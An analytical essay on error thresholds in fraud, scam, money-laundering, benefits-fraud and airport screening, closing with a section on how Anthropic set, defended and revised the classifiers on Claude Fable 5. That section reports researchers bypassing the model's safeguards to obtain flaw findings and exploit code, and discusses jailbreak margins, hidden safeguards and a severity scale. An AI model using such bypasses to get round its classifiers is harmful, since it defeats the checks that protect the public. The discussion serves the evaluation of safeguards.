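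Acquirers face tighter limits on all their merchants combined. *What are the thresholds for disputes and fraud*, by the payment company Checkout.com, lists a ratio of 0.5% as "above standard" and 0.7% as "excessive" from January 2026. An acquirer with many merchants close to 1.5% would exceed its own limit, so it has a reason to pressure merchants who are still within theirs.

After a second breach within 12 months, Visa charges fees on later cases. Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)* lists a fee of $8 per dispute or fraud report for a merchant over the limit. A merchant with 2,000 such cases would pay $16,000. For a merchant with large profit margins, the fee is more like a price than a ban, and paying it may cost less than turning away honest customers.

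Visa also limits "enumeration", in which criminals try many card numbers to find ones that work. A merchant breaches the limit when it has at least 300,000 such attempts and they make up at least 20% of its requests for approval. Declined attempts count too, so a merchant can breach the limit even if the issuers stop every attempt. This gives it a reason to block the attackers before their requests reach Visa.

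Visa's 1.5% and Europe's 0.13% are not directly comparable, because Visa's figure is a share of the number of payments and includes ordinary complaints, while Europe's is a share of the money paid and covers only fraud. Visa's limit for merchants is also meant to catch the worst ones, whereas the European rates determine which firms can have a privilege. Neither Visa's ratios nor the European rule counts honest customers whose payments were declined.

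### Making banks refund scam victims

Strong authentication doesn't stop a criminal who persuades the real customer to send the money herself. In Britain this is called an authorised push payment scam. The customer passes every check because she believes she is paying her builder, for example, or moving her savings to safety.

Until October 2024, British banks refunded scam victims under a voluntary code. The Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams performance report* (2026) found that banks returned 60% of the money in cases from the months before the rules changed, and that a victim's chances of a refund depended heavily on her bank. Refunds are now compulsory for most scams, and the sending and receiving firms share the cost, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) explains.

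This rule changes the cost of missing a scam but sets no maximum for fraud, and each bank chooses its own threshold. Suppose stopping a legitimate transfer costs a bank £5 in staff time and annoyed customers. If the bank used to refund a tenth of each loss, missing a £1,000 scam cost it £100, and it should have stopped transfers with more than about a 5% chance of being scams. If it now pays half of a full refund, a miss costs £500 and the threshold falls to about 1%. The receiving bank pays the other half, so it has a reason to close accounts that scammers use, which the sending bank can't do.

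Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, a summary of an evaluation for the regulator, estimates that losses have so far fallen by about 21%, or £73 million a year, under the policy. A&O Shearman's *UK PSR independent review of APP reimbursement policy* (2026) reports that refunds rose from 54% to 65% of all claims, and to 97% of the claims that the policy covers. The overall rate is much lower because nearly a third of claims fall outside the policy.

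Some of the fall in losses might have happened anyway, since losses in the first half of 2024, before the rule, were already 18% lower than a year earlier. In the evaluation, the firms with the most fraud improved the most. The regulator sees this as evidence that the incentives work, but firms with unusually bad results often improve without any new rule. Frontier Economics' *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* covers only the first year and draws no conclusions about scams that unfold over a long time.

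One worry was that customers would become careless once they knew they would get their money back. The regulator reported no evidence of a significant effect. Firms can refuse a refund if the customer didn't take enough care, but they rejected only 3% of claims for this reason in the first 18 months (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026). This low rate could mean that customers were careful or that the standard of care is easy to meet.

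### Money laundering and "crying wolf"

Banks also look for money laundering, in which criminals disguise where their money came from. A bank usually loses nothing when it misses a case. But it has to report suspicious transactions to a government agency, which decides what to investigate, and it can be fined for failing to report one. Reporting an innocent customer costs the bank little more than the paperwork.

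In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, Takáts (2006) modelled what happens when the fines are too high. Banks protect themselves by reporting less and less suspicious transactions. The agency uses the reports to choose its targets, so each extra report of an innocent transaction makes the rest less informative. In the extreme case, banks report everything and the agency knows no more than if they had reported nothing.

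In an invented example, a report costs a bank $50, and the bank expects to pay $50,000 for a missed case. Under the cost rule, it should report any transaction with a risk above about 0.1%. If the expected fine rises to $5 million, the threshold drops to about 0.001%. The agency can investigate 500 reports and can't tell which are the most promising.

| | Moderate fines | Very high fines |
|---|---|---|
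| Reports | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Real cases among them | 60 | 90 |
| Real cases found in 500 investigations | 30 | about 1 |

The banks' recall improves by half, but the agency catches far fewer criminals. This resembles the hospital that fills with lightly injured patients, except that the bank has no reason to care about the queue. Lower fines would reduce the number of useless reports, and so would a fee for each report, because banks would then bear some of the cost of false positives. The extra reports would also do much less damage if the agency could rank the real cases near the top.

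Takáts found the available data consistent with his model, but Italian evidence suggests that pressure on banks can also improve their reports. *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared changes in reporting at inspected and uninspected banks. Inspections led banks to file more reports, especially when the authorities followed up with action. The increase was not limited to low-quality reports, although the crying-wolf model might lead one to expect that it would be.

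The two findings are compatible. A bank that has paid little attention to money laundering can find many real cases once an inspector visits. More pressure mainly produces bad reports only after the bank has run out of good leads. An inspector can also look at the quality of a bank's work, whereas a fine for a missed case punishes only misses. *Are Bankers “Crying Wolf”?* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) describes how regulators in the United States and Europe tried to reduce useless reports by moving from fixed reporting rules to an approach in which banks judge the risk. But a bank that fears a large fine may judge nearly everything to be risky.

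The harm to innocent customers is hard to see. Judge and Kashyap (2024) call the American system expansive and expensive, and note that it can affect people's access to financial services and their civil liberties, often in ways that are not apparent. They add that it gets very little public debate. An AI developer that faced heavy penalties for harmful answers and none for needless refusals would have much the same incentives as these banks.

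### Michigan's automated fraud accusations

In October 2013 Michigan began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had cheated to get unemployment benefits. It could find someone guilty of fraud without a human checking the case. Over nearly two years it flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state later reviewed some of them and found that the system had been wrong in 93%. That figure is for decisions the computer had made, according to the Associated Press (2017).

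Government Technology, a trade publication, reports that Michigan fined people four times the amount it thought they had wrongly received, the highest such penalty in the country. Many owed tens of thousands of dollars, and the state took money from their wages and tax refunds. A wider review in 2017 covered more than 62,000 people who had been penalized for fraud and had not appealed. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that the state reversed about 44,000 of these cases.

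A 93% error rate among flagged cases means a precision of 7%, which would be acceptable in American mammography. But a suspicious mammogram leads to more tests before any treatment, whereas Michigan went straight from the flag to the penalty. MiDAS might have been a reasonable way to choose cases for an investigator to review. The state now requires a human to verify each finding of fraud.

Michigan's agency also had little financial reason to avoid false positives. A bank that wrongly declines a payment may lose the customer, but the agency could collect a large penalty from someone it wrongly accused. It often collected nothing, and it owed refunds in only 13% of the cases it had reversed by May 2017, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Still, a false accusation cost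 the agency almost nothing until the victim fought back, and an institution that loses no money on false positives has no financial reason to set a higher threshold.

Appeals didn't correct the problem in time. According to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016), the backlog of cases waiting for a judge reached more than 26,000 in April 2015. The 44,000 reversals in the wider review were all for people who had never appealed, so the number of successful appeals would have badly understated the number of false accusations. A developer that estimated its false positives from users' complaints could also undercount them.

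Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, said that running the system without human involvement had broken federal law. If so, nobody enforced that law for nearly two years. Government Technology reports that officials should have known about a problem with the system's data more than a year before they stopped using it without human checks. A limit on false positives could have exposed the failure much earlier, and checking compliance would have taken little work. If 93% of the accusations were wrong, a careful review of 20 randomly chosen cases would, on average, have found 18 or 19 mistakes.

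## Airport screening: secret detection standards and covert tests

Airport staff can check an alarm by opening the bag, so they discover false positives almost at once. Misses are harder to count than in banking or medicine, because real bombs are extremely rare and a passenger who carries a knife through unnoticed has no reason to report it. Governments therefore measure misses by testing machines on explosives in a laboratory before airports can use them, and by sending undercover staff through checkpoints with hidden weapons.

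### How a machine gets certified

In December 1988 a bomb in a suitcase destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. Until then the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had worked mainly on weapons detectors and on one bomb detector that used neutrons, according to an audit quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation (1994). After the bombing, the FAA supported other technologies and set a standard for machines that screen checked bags. The first machine to be certified was the CTX-5000 scanner, in 1994, according to the National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998).

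The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, say the critical measures are the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the number of bags a machine can process. A machine must reach a minimum detection rate for every category of explosive and a higher minimum on average, so a high rate for one category can't make up for a low rate in another. Its false alarm rate must stay below a ceiling. The test covers only the machine, not the officers who check its alarms.

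A detection rate also depends on how much explosive the testers use. The Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reported that the neutron machine only had to detect amounts significantly larger than the amount needed to destroy an airliner. The machine could have found every test bomb of the required size and still missed a smaller one that would bring down a plane.

Most machines that screen checked bags are now CT scanners, which build a three-dimensional X-ray image. Because they can't identify explosives directly, software estimates each object's density and mass and raises an alarm if they match those of a listed explosive. Some harmless objects match too. In 2013 a National Academies committee reported that the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) had put detection first and had many false alarms as a result. Each percentage point in the false alarm rate cost the government millions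 of dollars a year, mostly in staff time.

The TSA knew that false alarm rates could be substantially higher in airports than in certification tests, but it installed the machines because Congress had required it to scan all checked bags by the end of 2002. The committee tried to find out what caused the false alarms, but nobody had analysed the machines' records comprehensively. It also couldn't learn how many bags went to a hand search because the scanner could not assess them.

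### Secret standards and public audits

The government keeps the required rates secret. TSA's notice on machines that test swabs for traces of explosive, *Explosives Trace Detection Systems; certification criteria*, cites national security and the agency's rules on sensitive information. Someone who knew which explosives a machine must detect, and in what amounts, could choose a different explosive or bring slightly less.

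Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the limits make sense. A National Academies committee recommended in 1993 that airlines, airports and manufacturers help write the standard, which would at least let people who bear some of the costs see it. *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (Harper, Mueller and Stewart, 2013) argues that the TSA could publish a cost-benefit analysis without revealing technical details. This seems right, since a terrorist would learn little from the total cost of a scanner programme or the attack rate that would justify it.

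Public audits give some idea of how the standards work in practice. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that the TSA took two to seven years to get equipment that met a new detection standard into airports. Machines can also get worse after certification. In 2015 and 2016, the Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent, tested a sample of trace detectors and liquid scanners already in use. Security Magazine reports that some no longer met the required detection rate, false alarm rate or both. According to Passenger Terminal Today, GAO still said in October 2023 that certification and daily calibration did not ensure that machines kept meeting the requirements. Machines are difficult to test properly in a working airport because testers can't bring in live explosives.

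### What the covert tests found

In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through US checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts (Fishel, Thomas and colleagues, *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, 2015). Government officials confirmed the figure to CNN (*TSA screeners failed tests to detect explosives, weapons*, 2015). In one test, an investigator set off a metal detector, but the officers who searched him by hand missed the fake explosive taped to his back (Washington Examiner, *TSA missed 95 percent of weapons, explosives in security tests*).

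The 70 attempts were not a random sample of what real attackers might do, because the investigators set out to beat the system and probably knew more about it than most terrorists would. If the attempts had been a random sample, the true miss rate would be between about 88% and 99%.

The Homeland Security secretary had ordered changes as soon as he learned of the initial findings. The TSA said that several were already in place but did not identify them. After the news broke, the secretary also reassigned the agency's acting head. That September the department's inspector general, John Roth, described tests at eight airports and blamed the technology, the procedures and human error (The Washington Times (2015)). The problem was an old one. Roth told the Senate in 2016 that his office had carried out eight such audits since 2004 (Roth (2016), *Frustrated Travelers*).

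In 2017 undercover staff still got through more than 70% of the time, and the inspector general made eight classified recommendations. IFSEC Global, a trade publication, called that failure rate a dramatic improvement on 2015. Nobody outside the government can tell whether it was, because they don't know how many tests there were or how hard they were.

Even with the same staff and machines, the share of hidden items found in covert tests depends heavily on how hard the tests are. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1,200 covert tests at a European airport, where screeners found 79% of the hidden items. By their model, an average screener at one of the airport's checkpoints would find a gun in about 82% of the easiest tests and 35% of the hardest. A "miss rate" for an AI safeguard is similarly hard to interpret if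 the developer doesn't say how skilled its testers were.

### How certified machines can miss so much

The standard for checked-bag scanners doesn't apply to the passenger checkpoint, where the 2015 tests took place. Checkpoint equipment has its own requirements, but even a machine that meets them is only one part of the process. Suppose a body scanner alarms on 90% of the threats in its certification test. Undercover testers use those threats in half their attempts. In the other half, they use materials or hiding places that the scanner detects only 20% of the time. Overall, the scanner alarms on 55% of their attempts. If officers find the item after 30% of those alarms, the checkpoint catches about 17% of the threats and misses 83%, even though the scanner performs as certified.

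False alarms can make the officers' searches worse. The 2013 committee cited research suggesting that screeners who see many false alarms come to expect alarms to be false. In the example, improving the officers' searches would help far more than a better scanner, because even a scanner that alarmed on every threat would raise the share caught only to 30%.

### Missing what is rarely there

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers search cluttered images somewhat like those on a baggage screener's monitor. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe's team suggested that people give up each search sooner after a long run of images without a target.

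In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff tested whether the volunteers had really failed to see the targets. Twenty young adults each searched 1,400 images for tools among toys, fruit, birds and clothes. Half could press a key to change their previous answer.

| Share of images with a target | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---|---|
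| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Before using the correction key, the second group missed 27% of the rarest targets. So in most of these cases they had noticed the target but had already pressed the wrong button out of habit. Fleck and Mitroff recommend letting screeners correct themselves, for example by running the belt backwards. They admit that the link to airports is weak, since their volunteers were not professionals and took less than three seconds per image.

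False alarms also fell, from 0.70% of empty images when targets were common to 0.06% when they were rarest. The volunteers behaved as though they had raised their threshold. Under the cost rule, a lower base rate also calls for a higher threshold, but only if the costs of the two errors stay the same. A screener who relaxes after a thousand harmless bags probably isn't making that calculation.

Data from the phone game Airport Scanner suggest that the rarity of each kind of item affects whether people find it, in addition to how often items of any kind appear. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time (Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*). Someone reviewing an AI monitor's alerts could likewise be good at spotting common scams but poor at spotting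 a kind of attack she has never seen.

Slowing people down doesn't seem to help them find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven attempted remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. The only one that improved detection was mixing in bursts of images with frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also increased false alarms. A later study found the same benefit in airport screeners, who kept spotting more banned items after a burst had ended (Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*).

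### Fictional threats

Many airports insert stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of real bags, usually in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener presses the alarm button, the system immediately shows her whether the threat was one of the inserted images. The practice makes threats less rare, gives her feedback and produces a score. In the European Union, a screener who scores below a set minimum must retrain, and at many airports she must pass a test before returning to work.

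Buser and colleagues checked these scores against the covert tests, using 1.2 million inserted images and 728 screeners over four years. Screeners with higher scores did better in the covert tests, but the scores overstated detection. The average score climbed to around 90%, compared with 79% in the covert tests. Screeners may have learned to recognise some of the images, and in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners judged about a third of the images to be unrealistic. Most of those showed a threat on top of loose items in a tray, where few terrorists would put it.

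Scoring an individual screener fairly takes many images. Buser and colleagues recommend that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflect real differences between screeners if a low score has consequences for someone's job. Reaching that level took 214 images per person on average, and 324 in the last six months of the study, when most screeners scored so well that it was hard to tell them apart. More than four-fifths of the screeners in the analysis had seen fewer than 324.

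Inserted threats also measure only missed threats, not false alarms. The airport's system counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but not how many of those were false alarms, since screeners had often correctly rejected a bag because a passenger had left a large bottle in it. A developer could similarly insert known harmful cases into a human reviewer's queue to measure misses, and known harmless ones to measure false alarms.

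### How likely an attack must be

Nobody knows how often terrorists would succeed without airport security. Stewart and Mueller (2011), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, avoid having to guess by calculating how often they would have to succeed for a measure to be worth its cost. Let $p$ be the number of attacks a year that would succeed without the measure, $L$ the loss from each, $R$ the share of the risk that the measure removes and $C$ its annual cost. The measure pays when

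$$p > \frac{C}{L \times R}$$

For body scanners, $C$ was $1.2 billion. Stewart and Mueller assumed that an attack would cost between $2 billion and $50 billion, including the wider damage to the economy, and that scanners would cut the risk by 5% to 10%. At the midpoints, $26 billion and 7.5%, the scanners break even at about 0.6 attacks a year, or more than one every two years. For 90% confidence that the scanners are worth their cost, there would have to be between 1.6 and 3.3 attacks a year. The break-even rate depends heavily on the loss per attack. It is 8 attacks a year at $2 billion and about one every three years at $50 billion.

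The risk reduction looks small because scanners are only one of many obstacles. *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks* (Stewart and Mueller, 2018) lists 18, from police informers to the chance that the bomb fails or the aircraft survives the blast. Multiplying the chances of getting past each one puts an organised group's chance of destroying an airliner at about 7%. If the checkpoint stopped nobody, the figure would be about 10%.

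They then compared costs and benefits for most of the layers. The table shows five of them.

| Layer | Annual cost | Estimated chance of stopping a bomb plot | Worth the cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism task forces and police | $500 million | 25% | Yes |
| Sniffer dogs | $80 million | 5% | Yes |
| Mobile security patrols | $50 million | 5% | Yes |
| Behaviour detection officers | $200 million | 1% | No |
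| Air marshals | $1,055 million | 1% | No |

The percentages are mostly judgements converted into numbers. For example, "probably not" became 25%. Doubling or halving the percentage for one layer has little effect on the overall 93% risk reduction, but it can change whether that layer is worth its cost. If dogs stopped 1% of plots instead of 5%, their benefit would fall by about four-fifths.

### Deterrence and public confidence

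The 18-layer calculation assumes that terrorists have already decided to attack. By the same figures, removing the checkpoint and its document checks, which together cost $3.5 billion a year, would raise the chance that a plot succeeds by about 3.5 percentage points. At $26 billion per attack, keeping them prevents about $0.9 billion in expected losses per attempt, so they would need to face roughly four serious bomb attempts a year to pay for themselves. In 2018 Stewart and Mueller noted that no terrorist had tried to bomb an airliner in the United States for several decades.

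The calculation doesn't show that airports should close their checkpoints, because it leaves out guns and hijackings, and because the checkpoints themselves may be partly responsible for the lack of attempts. Stewart and Mueller estimate that including deterrence would raise the overall risk reduction from 93% to more than 98%. Much of the case for a checkpoint therefore depends on deterrence, which detection tests can't measure.

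The security writer Bruce Schneier has argued since 2008 that screening doesn't have to find every weapon, because a terrorist caught with a bomb is in serious trouble. A 50% chance of arrest might deter most plotters. The 4% rate in the 2015 tests probably wouldn't if they knew about it, and *TSA Not Detecting Weapons at Security Checkpoints* (Schneier, 2015) calls that result bad.

Screening may also reassure people. A supporter of the neutron machine told the Flight Safety Foundation (1989) that removing airport X-ray machines would cause a great outcry, because the machines help passengers feel confident about flying. Stewart and Mueller leave this benefit out of their analysis of body scanners and expect it to be small, but they also leave out a possibly larger harm. They cite an estimate that aviation security leads to 500 or more extra road deaths a year, because some people drive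 to avoid it. At the $6.5 million per life they use elsewhere, those deaths would cost more than $3 billion a year, well over twice the price of the scanners.

### Why the rules changed

Body scanners spread quickly after a man tried to blow up a flight to Detroit on Christmas Day 2009 with explosives hidden in his underwear. GAO doubted that a scanner would have detected the explosives, and the TSA decided to buy the machines without first doing a cost-benefit analysis, so the purchase looks more like a response to public alarm than the result of a new calculation. The 2015 changes had a firmer basis, because the Homeland Security secretary ordered them in response to the covert test results, before those results became public.

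Trusted-traveller lanes match screening to passengers' estimated risk. Under the TSA's PreCheck programme, passengers who pass a background check go through lighter screening, so officers can spend more time on everyone else. Stewart and Mueller estimate that this makes the checkpoint nearly 40% less likely to stop a low-risk passenger with a bomb and nearly 30% more likely to stop a high-risk one. If half of all passengers use PreCheck, they estimate that the checkpoint's overall chance of stopping a bomber rises from 25% to 30%. This approach follows from the cost rule when two groups have different base rates, and some AI developers apply the same idea when they relax safeguards for verified users. PreCheck works only if the background check is good, since a terrorist who passed it would face the weaker screening.

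In 2016 the TSA was still spending about $200 million a year on behaviour detection, without good evidence that it worked. Officers watched passengers for signs of stress or deception and sent some for extra screening. GAO found that a 2011 study meant to validate these signs had used unreliable data and did not show that they were effective. Of the 25 officers GAO interviewed, 21 said some of the signs were subjective, and the share of passengers sent for extra screening varied significantly between airports. The TSA responded by trying to define the signs better and checking that officers followed the procedures. This might have made officers more consistent, but it could not show that they were picking out the right people.

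In July 2025 the TSA ended its rule that most passengers take off their shoes, which was prompted by a failed shoe bombing in 2001. The government credited better technology and other layers of security, and promised shorter queues. Because the detection rates are secret, outsiders can't tell whether scanners had become good enough at finding shoe bombs or officials had decided to accept slightly more risk for convenience.

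Europe's 100 ml limit on liquids has changed more closely with scanner technology. Some airports with CT scanners had stopped enforcing it, but the European Union reimposed it in September 2024 because of doubts about how well the scanners worked. In July 2025 the EU began allowing larger containers again at airports with a scanner that had passed new tests.

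## How the Claude Fable 5 classifiers were set, contested and revised

When the TSA let passengers keep their shoes on, outsiders could not tell whether scanners had improved or officials had accepted more risk. Anthropic revised the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, an AI model, five times between June and November 2026, and those revisions raise the same question. But Anthropic published far more about its choices than airports do, so readers can often answer it at least in part.

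Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use. The model is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the public version came with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When they flag a request, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. This fallback, as Anthropic calls it, harms an honest user less than a refusal would, so the cost rule justifies a lower threshold. Developers who connect their own software to the model are worse off. Their flagged requests fail unless they set up a fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which describes the model's safety tests.

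### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless. It calls this band of requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through, so the classifiers miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the extra false positives would frustrate users.

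The margin also helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, real harm starts at 60, and an attacker finds a disguise that lowers every score by 15 points. If the threshold is 60, requests that would normally score up to 75 now get through, including some harmful ones. If the threshold is 40, only requests that would normally score up to 55 get through, all of which are harmless. The attacker then needs a much better disguise to get a harmful request through. The cost rule leaves out this benefit because it assumes that nobody is tampering with the score.

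For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories. The table shows how it meant Fable 5 to treat them in July.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware | block |
| High-risk dual use | authorised break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other models can't find | block until Anthropic can better restrict access to trusted users |
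| Low-risk dual use | scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | debugging, fixing known flaws, analysing logs, security training | allow, apart from some false positives |

Much of the high-risk category is everyday work for security professionals. A company may hire someone to break into its own network, and that person's requests can look the same as a criminal's. Blocking them is a false positive, even though the classifier worked as Anthropic intended.

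The line between high-risk and low-risk flaw-finding depends on what other models can do, which fits the cost rule. A request can therefore change category when a competitor releases a better model.

### Why Anthropic blocked almost all biology

Earlier Claude models blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic blocked a much wider range with Fable 5 because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and because the model had become good at real scientific work. In one test, models predicted how a genetic change would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, a skill that is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Mythos-class models did better than specialised software, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Anthropic judged that the model still could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a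 new kind of biological weapon, but was much less sure of this than it had been for earlier models.

Harmful and useful biology are also hard to tell apart. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. Anthropic therefore launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months for everyone, including the many who never ask about biology.

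In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended the choice in similar terms. He argued that without the strict safeguards, users would have had Opus for all of their requests instead of about 5% of them. This is a good argument for launching, but it can't show that Anthropic chose the best threshold. It compares the classifier only with blocking everyone, which is one of the two comparisons in a net benefit analysis.

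Anthropic reported fallbacks in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so the rate per request must have been lower. If every session had 20 requests and each request had an independent 0.25% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions would include a fallback. That rate per request would still be five times the share of queries that Anthropic's newest weapons classifiers had refused in earlier tests.

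The false positives were also spread unevenly across subjects. A tester who publishes as seconds0 gave Fable 5 120 harmless exam questions. The classifiers blocked all 15 on school biology, 11 of 15 on virology, and none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The overall rate was 36%, but it depends on the mix of subjects and would have been 57% without those last three. The tester called the result a misfire, noting that school biology was blocked more often than virology. With 15 questions in each subject, that difference could be chance. Anthropic had set out to block nearly everything biological, so the high rate was deliberate.

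### From hidden to visible safeguards

Anthropic also worried that Fable 5 could help other companies build powerful AI without adequate safeguards, so it limited the model's help with developing advanced language models. At first, the model gave users no sign when this happened. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

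Researchers protested. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* objected that there is no clear border between building advanced language models and other AI research, including safety research, and pointed out that Anthropic's classifiers had often flagged harmless requests before. A researcher flagged by mistake would have had no way of knowing that the model was deliberately giving worse answers.

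Anthropic reversed its decision within two days, and by 11 June flagged requests went to an Opus model, as with the other safeguards. LeoDex's *Anthropic Reverses Secret Claude Safeguard After AI Community Backlash* quotes the company's explanation that hidden safeguards can be narrower and so cause very few false positives, but that this was "the wrong tradeoff". People who can see a block can reword their request until it gets through, so a visible classifier has to cover more ground to catch the same attackers.

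Anthropic thus accepted more false positives without any improvement in accuracy, but each one did much less harm. Suppose a hidden safeguard wrongly affects 3 requests in 10,000 and each error wastes a day of a researcher's work. A visible safeguard could wrongly affect 10 in 10,000 and still do far less damage if each error wasted five minutes. A limit on the false positive rate alone would have favoured the hidden safeguard.

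### The suspension and the return

On 12 June the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. This had the same error rates as flagging every request, with no misses and a false positive for every harmless request.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that many weaker ones could identify the same flaws, and that all the models it tested could produce the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and had unlocked routine defensive work.

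Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that the government's letter had given no specific details. It argued that one narrow bypass was no reason to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases of advanced models. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound if its test results are right. Every screening programme in medicine or banking misses some cases, and Anthropic had said at launch that some jailbreaks would probably always exist. The statement is less convincing when it cites users' complaints that the safeguards were too broad as a sign that the safeguards were strong, because a poor classifier can block many harmless requests and still miss harmful ones.

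The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a retrained classifier. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. Like the certified detection rate of an airport scanner, this figure covers only the threat used in the test. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not give a number.

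If the bypass unlocked only routine defensive work, as Anthropic believed, blocking it prevented very little harm, and the cost rule alone would not justify the extra false positives. The retraining makes more sense as a step needed to get the model back to its users, and as a precaution in case Anthropic had underestimated the bypass.

### Grading misses by severity

The dispute had shown that developers and governments had no agreed way to judge how severe a jailbreak was. Soon after the return, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

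A reviewer scores a jailbreak on four points and adds up the scores.

| Score | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | the jailbreak takes attackers far beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | the same technique works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | turning the technique into a working attack takes little effort or skill with AI models |
| Discoverability | the technique is public or easy to find |

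Adding the scores makes sense if each extra point multiplies the potential damage. A jailbreak that helps an attacker ten times as much, on ten times as many targets, could do about a hundred times the damage. Reviewers may raise the final level if they think the total understates the danger, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring ends, however easy the jailbreak is to find or use.

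Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw before anyone knew about it, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today the same output would score zero, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

By the same logic, the Amazon bypass would probably score zero if Anthropic's tests were right. The scale might therefore have left the dispute unsettled, but the argument would have been about capability gain, which outsiders can at least test by giving other models the same task.

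Grading misses by severity avoids a weakness of the surgeons' 5% limit, which counts every miss equally. If each level were four times as serious as the last, one CJS-4 jailbreak would count as much as 64 at CJS-1, and a developer could reasonably tolerate many minor jailbreaks to prevent a critical one. But the draft sets no limit on the number of jailbreaks at each level. Anthropic's firmest commitment is to start work on a fix immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe kind.

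The scale has other gaps. It grades only reported jailbreaks and covers only cybersecurity. It also gives a low discoverability score to a technique that takes months of specialist work, although a government with a large hacking team might have the time and the specialists. Reviewers could correct for this by raising the level, but the formula doesn't require them to.

### Loosening the safeguards

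Anthropic can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, by training a more accurate classifier, or by deciding that some requests it used to block are acceptable. The last change can look like better accuracy, because blocks fall and measured recall stays high, even though the system now answers requests it used to treat as harmful.

Most of the changes to Fable combined at least two of these.

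| Change in 2026 | Threshold | Accuracy | Definition of what to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June: visible safeguard for AI development | probably lower | no reported change | possibly broader |
| 1 July: return after the suspension | lower for routine coding | better against one bypass | no reported change |
| 7 August: biology update | probably higher | better, according to Anthropic | narrower |
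| 1 September: Fable 5.1 | unclear | better, according to Anthropic | narrower |
| 9 November: Fable 5.2 | unclear | probably better | no reported change |

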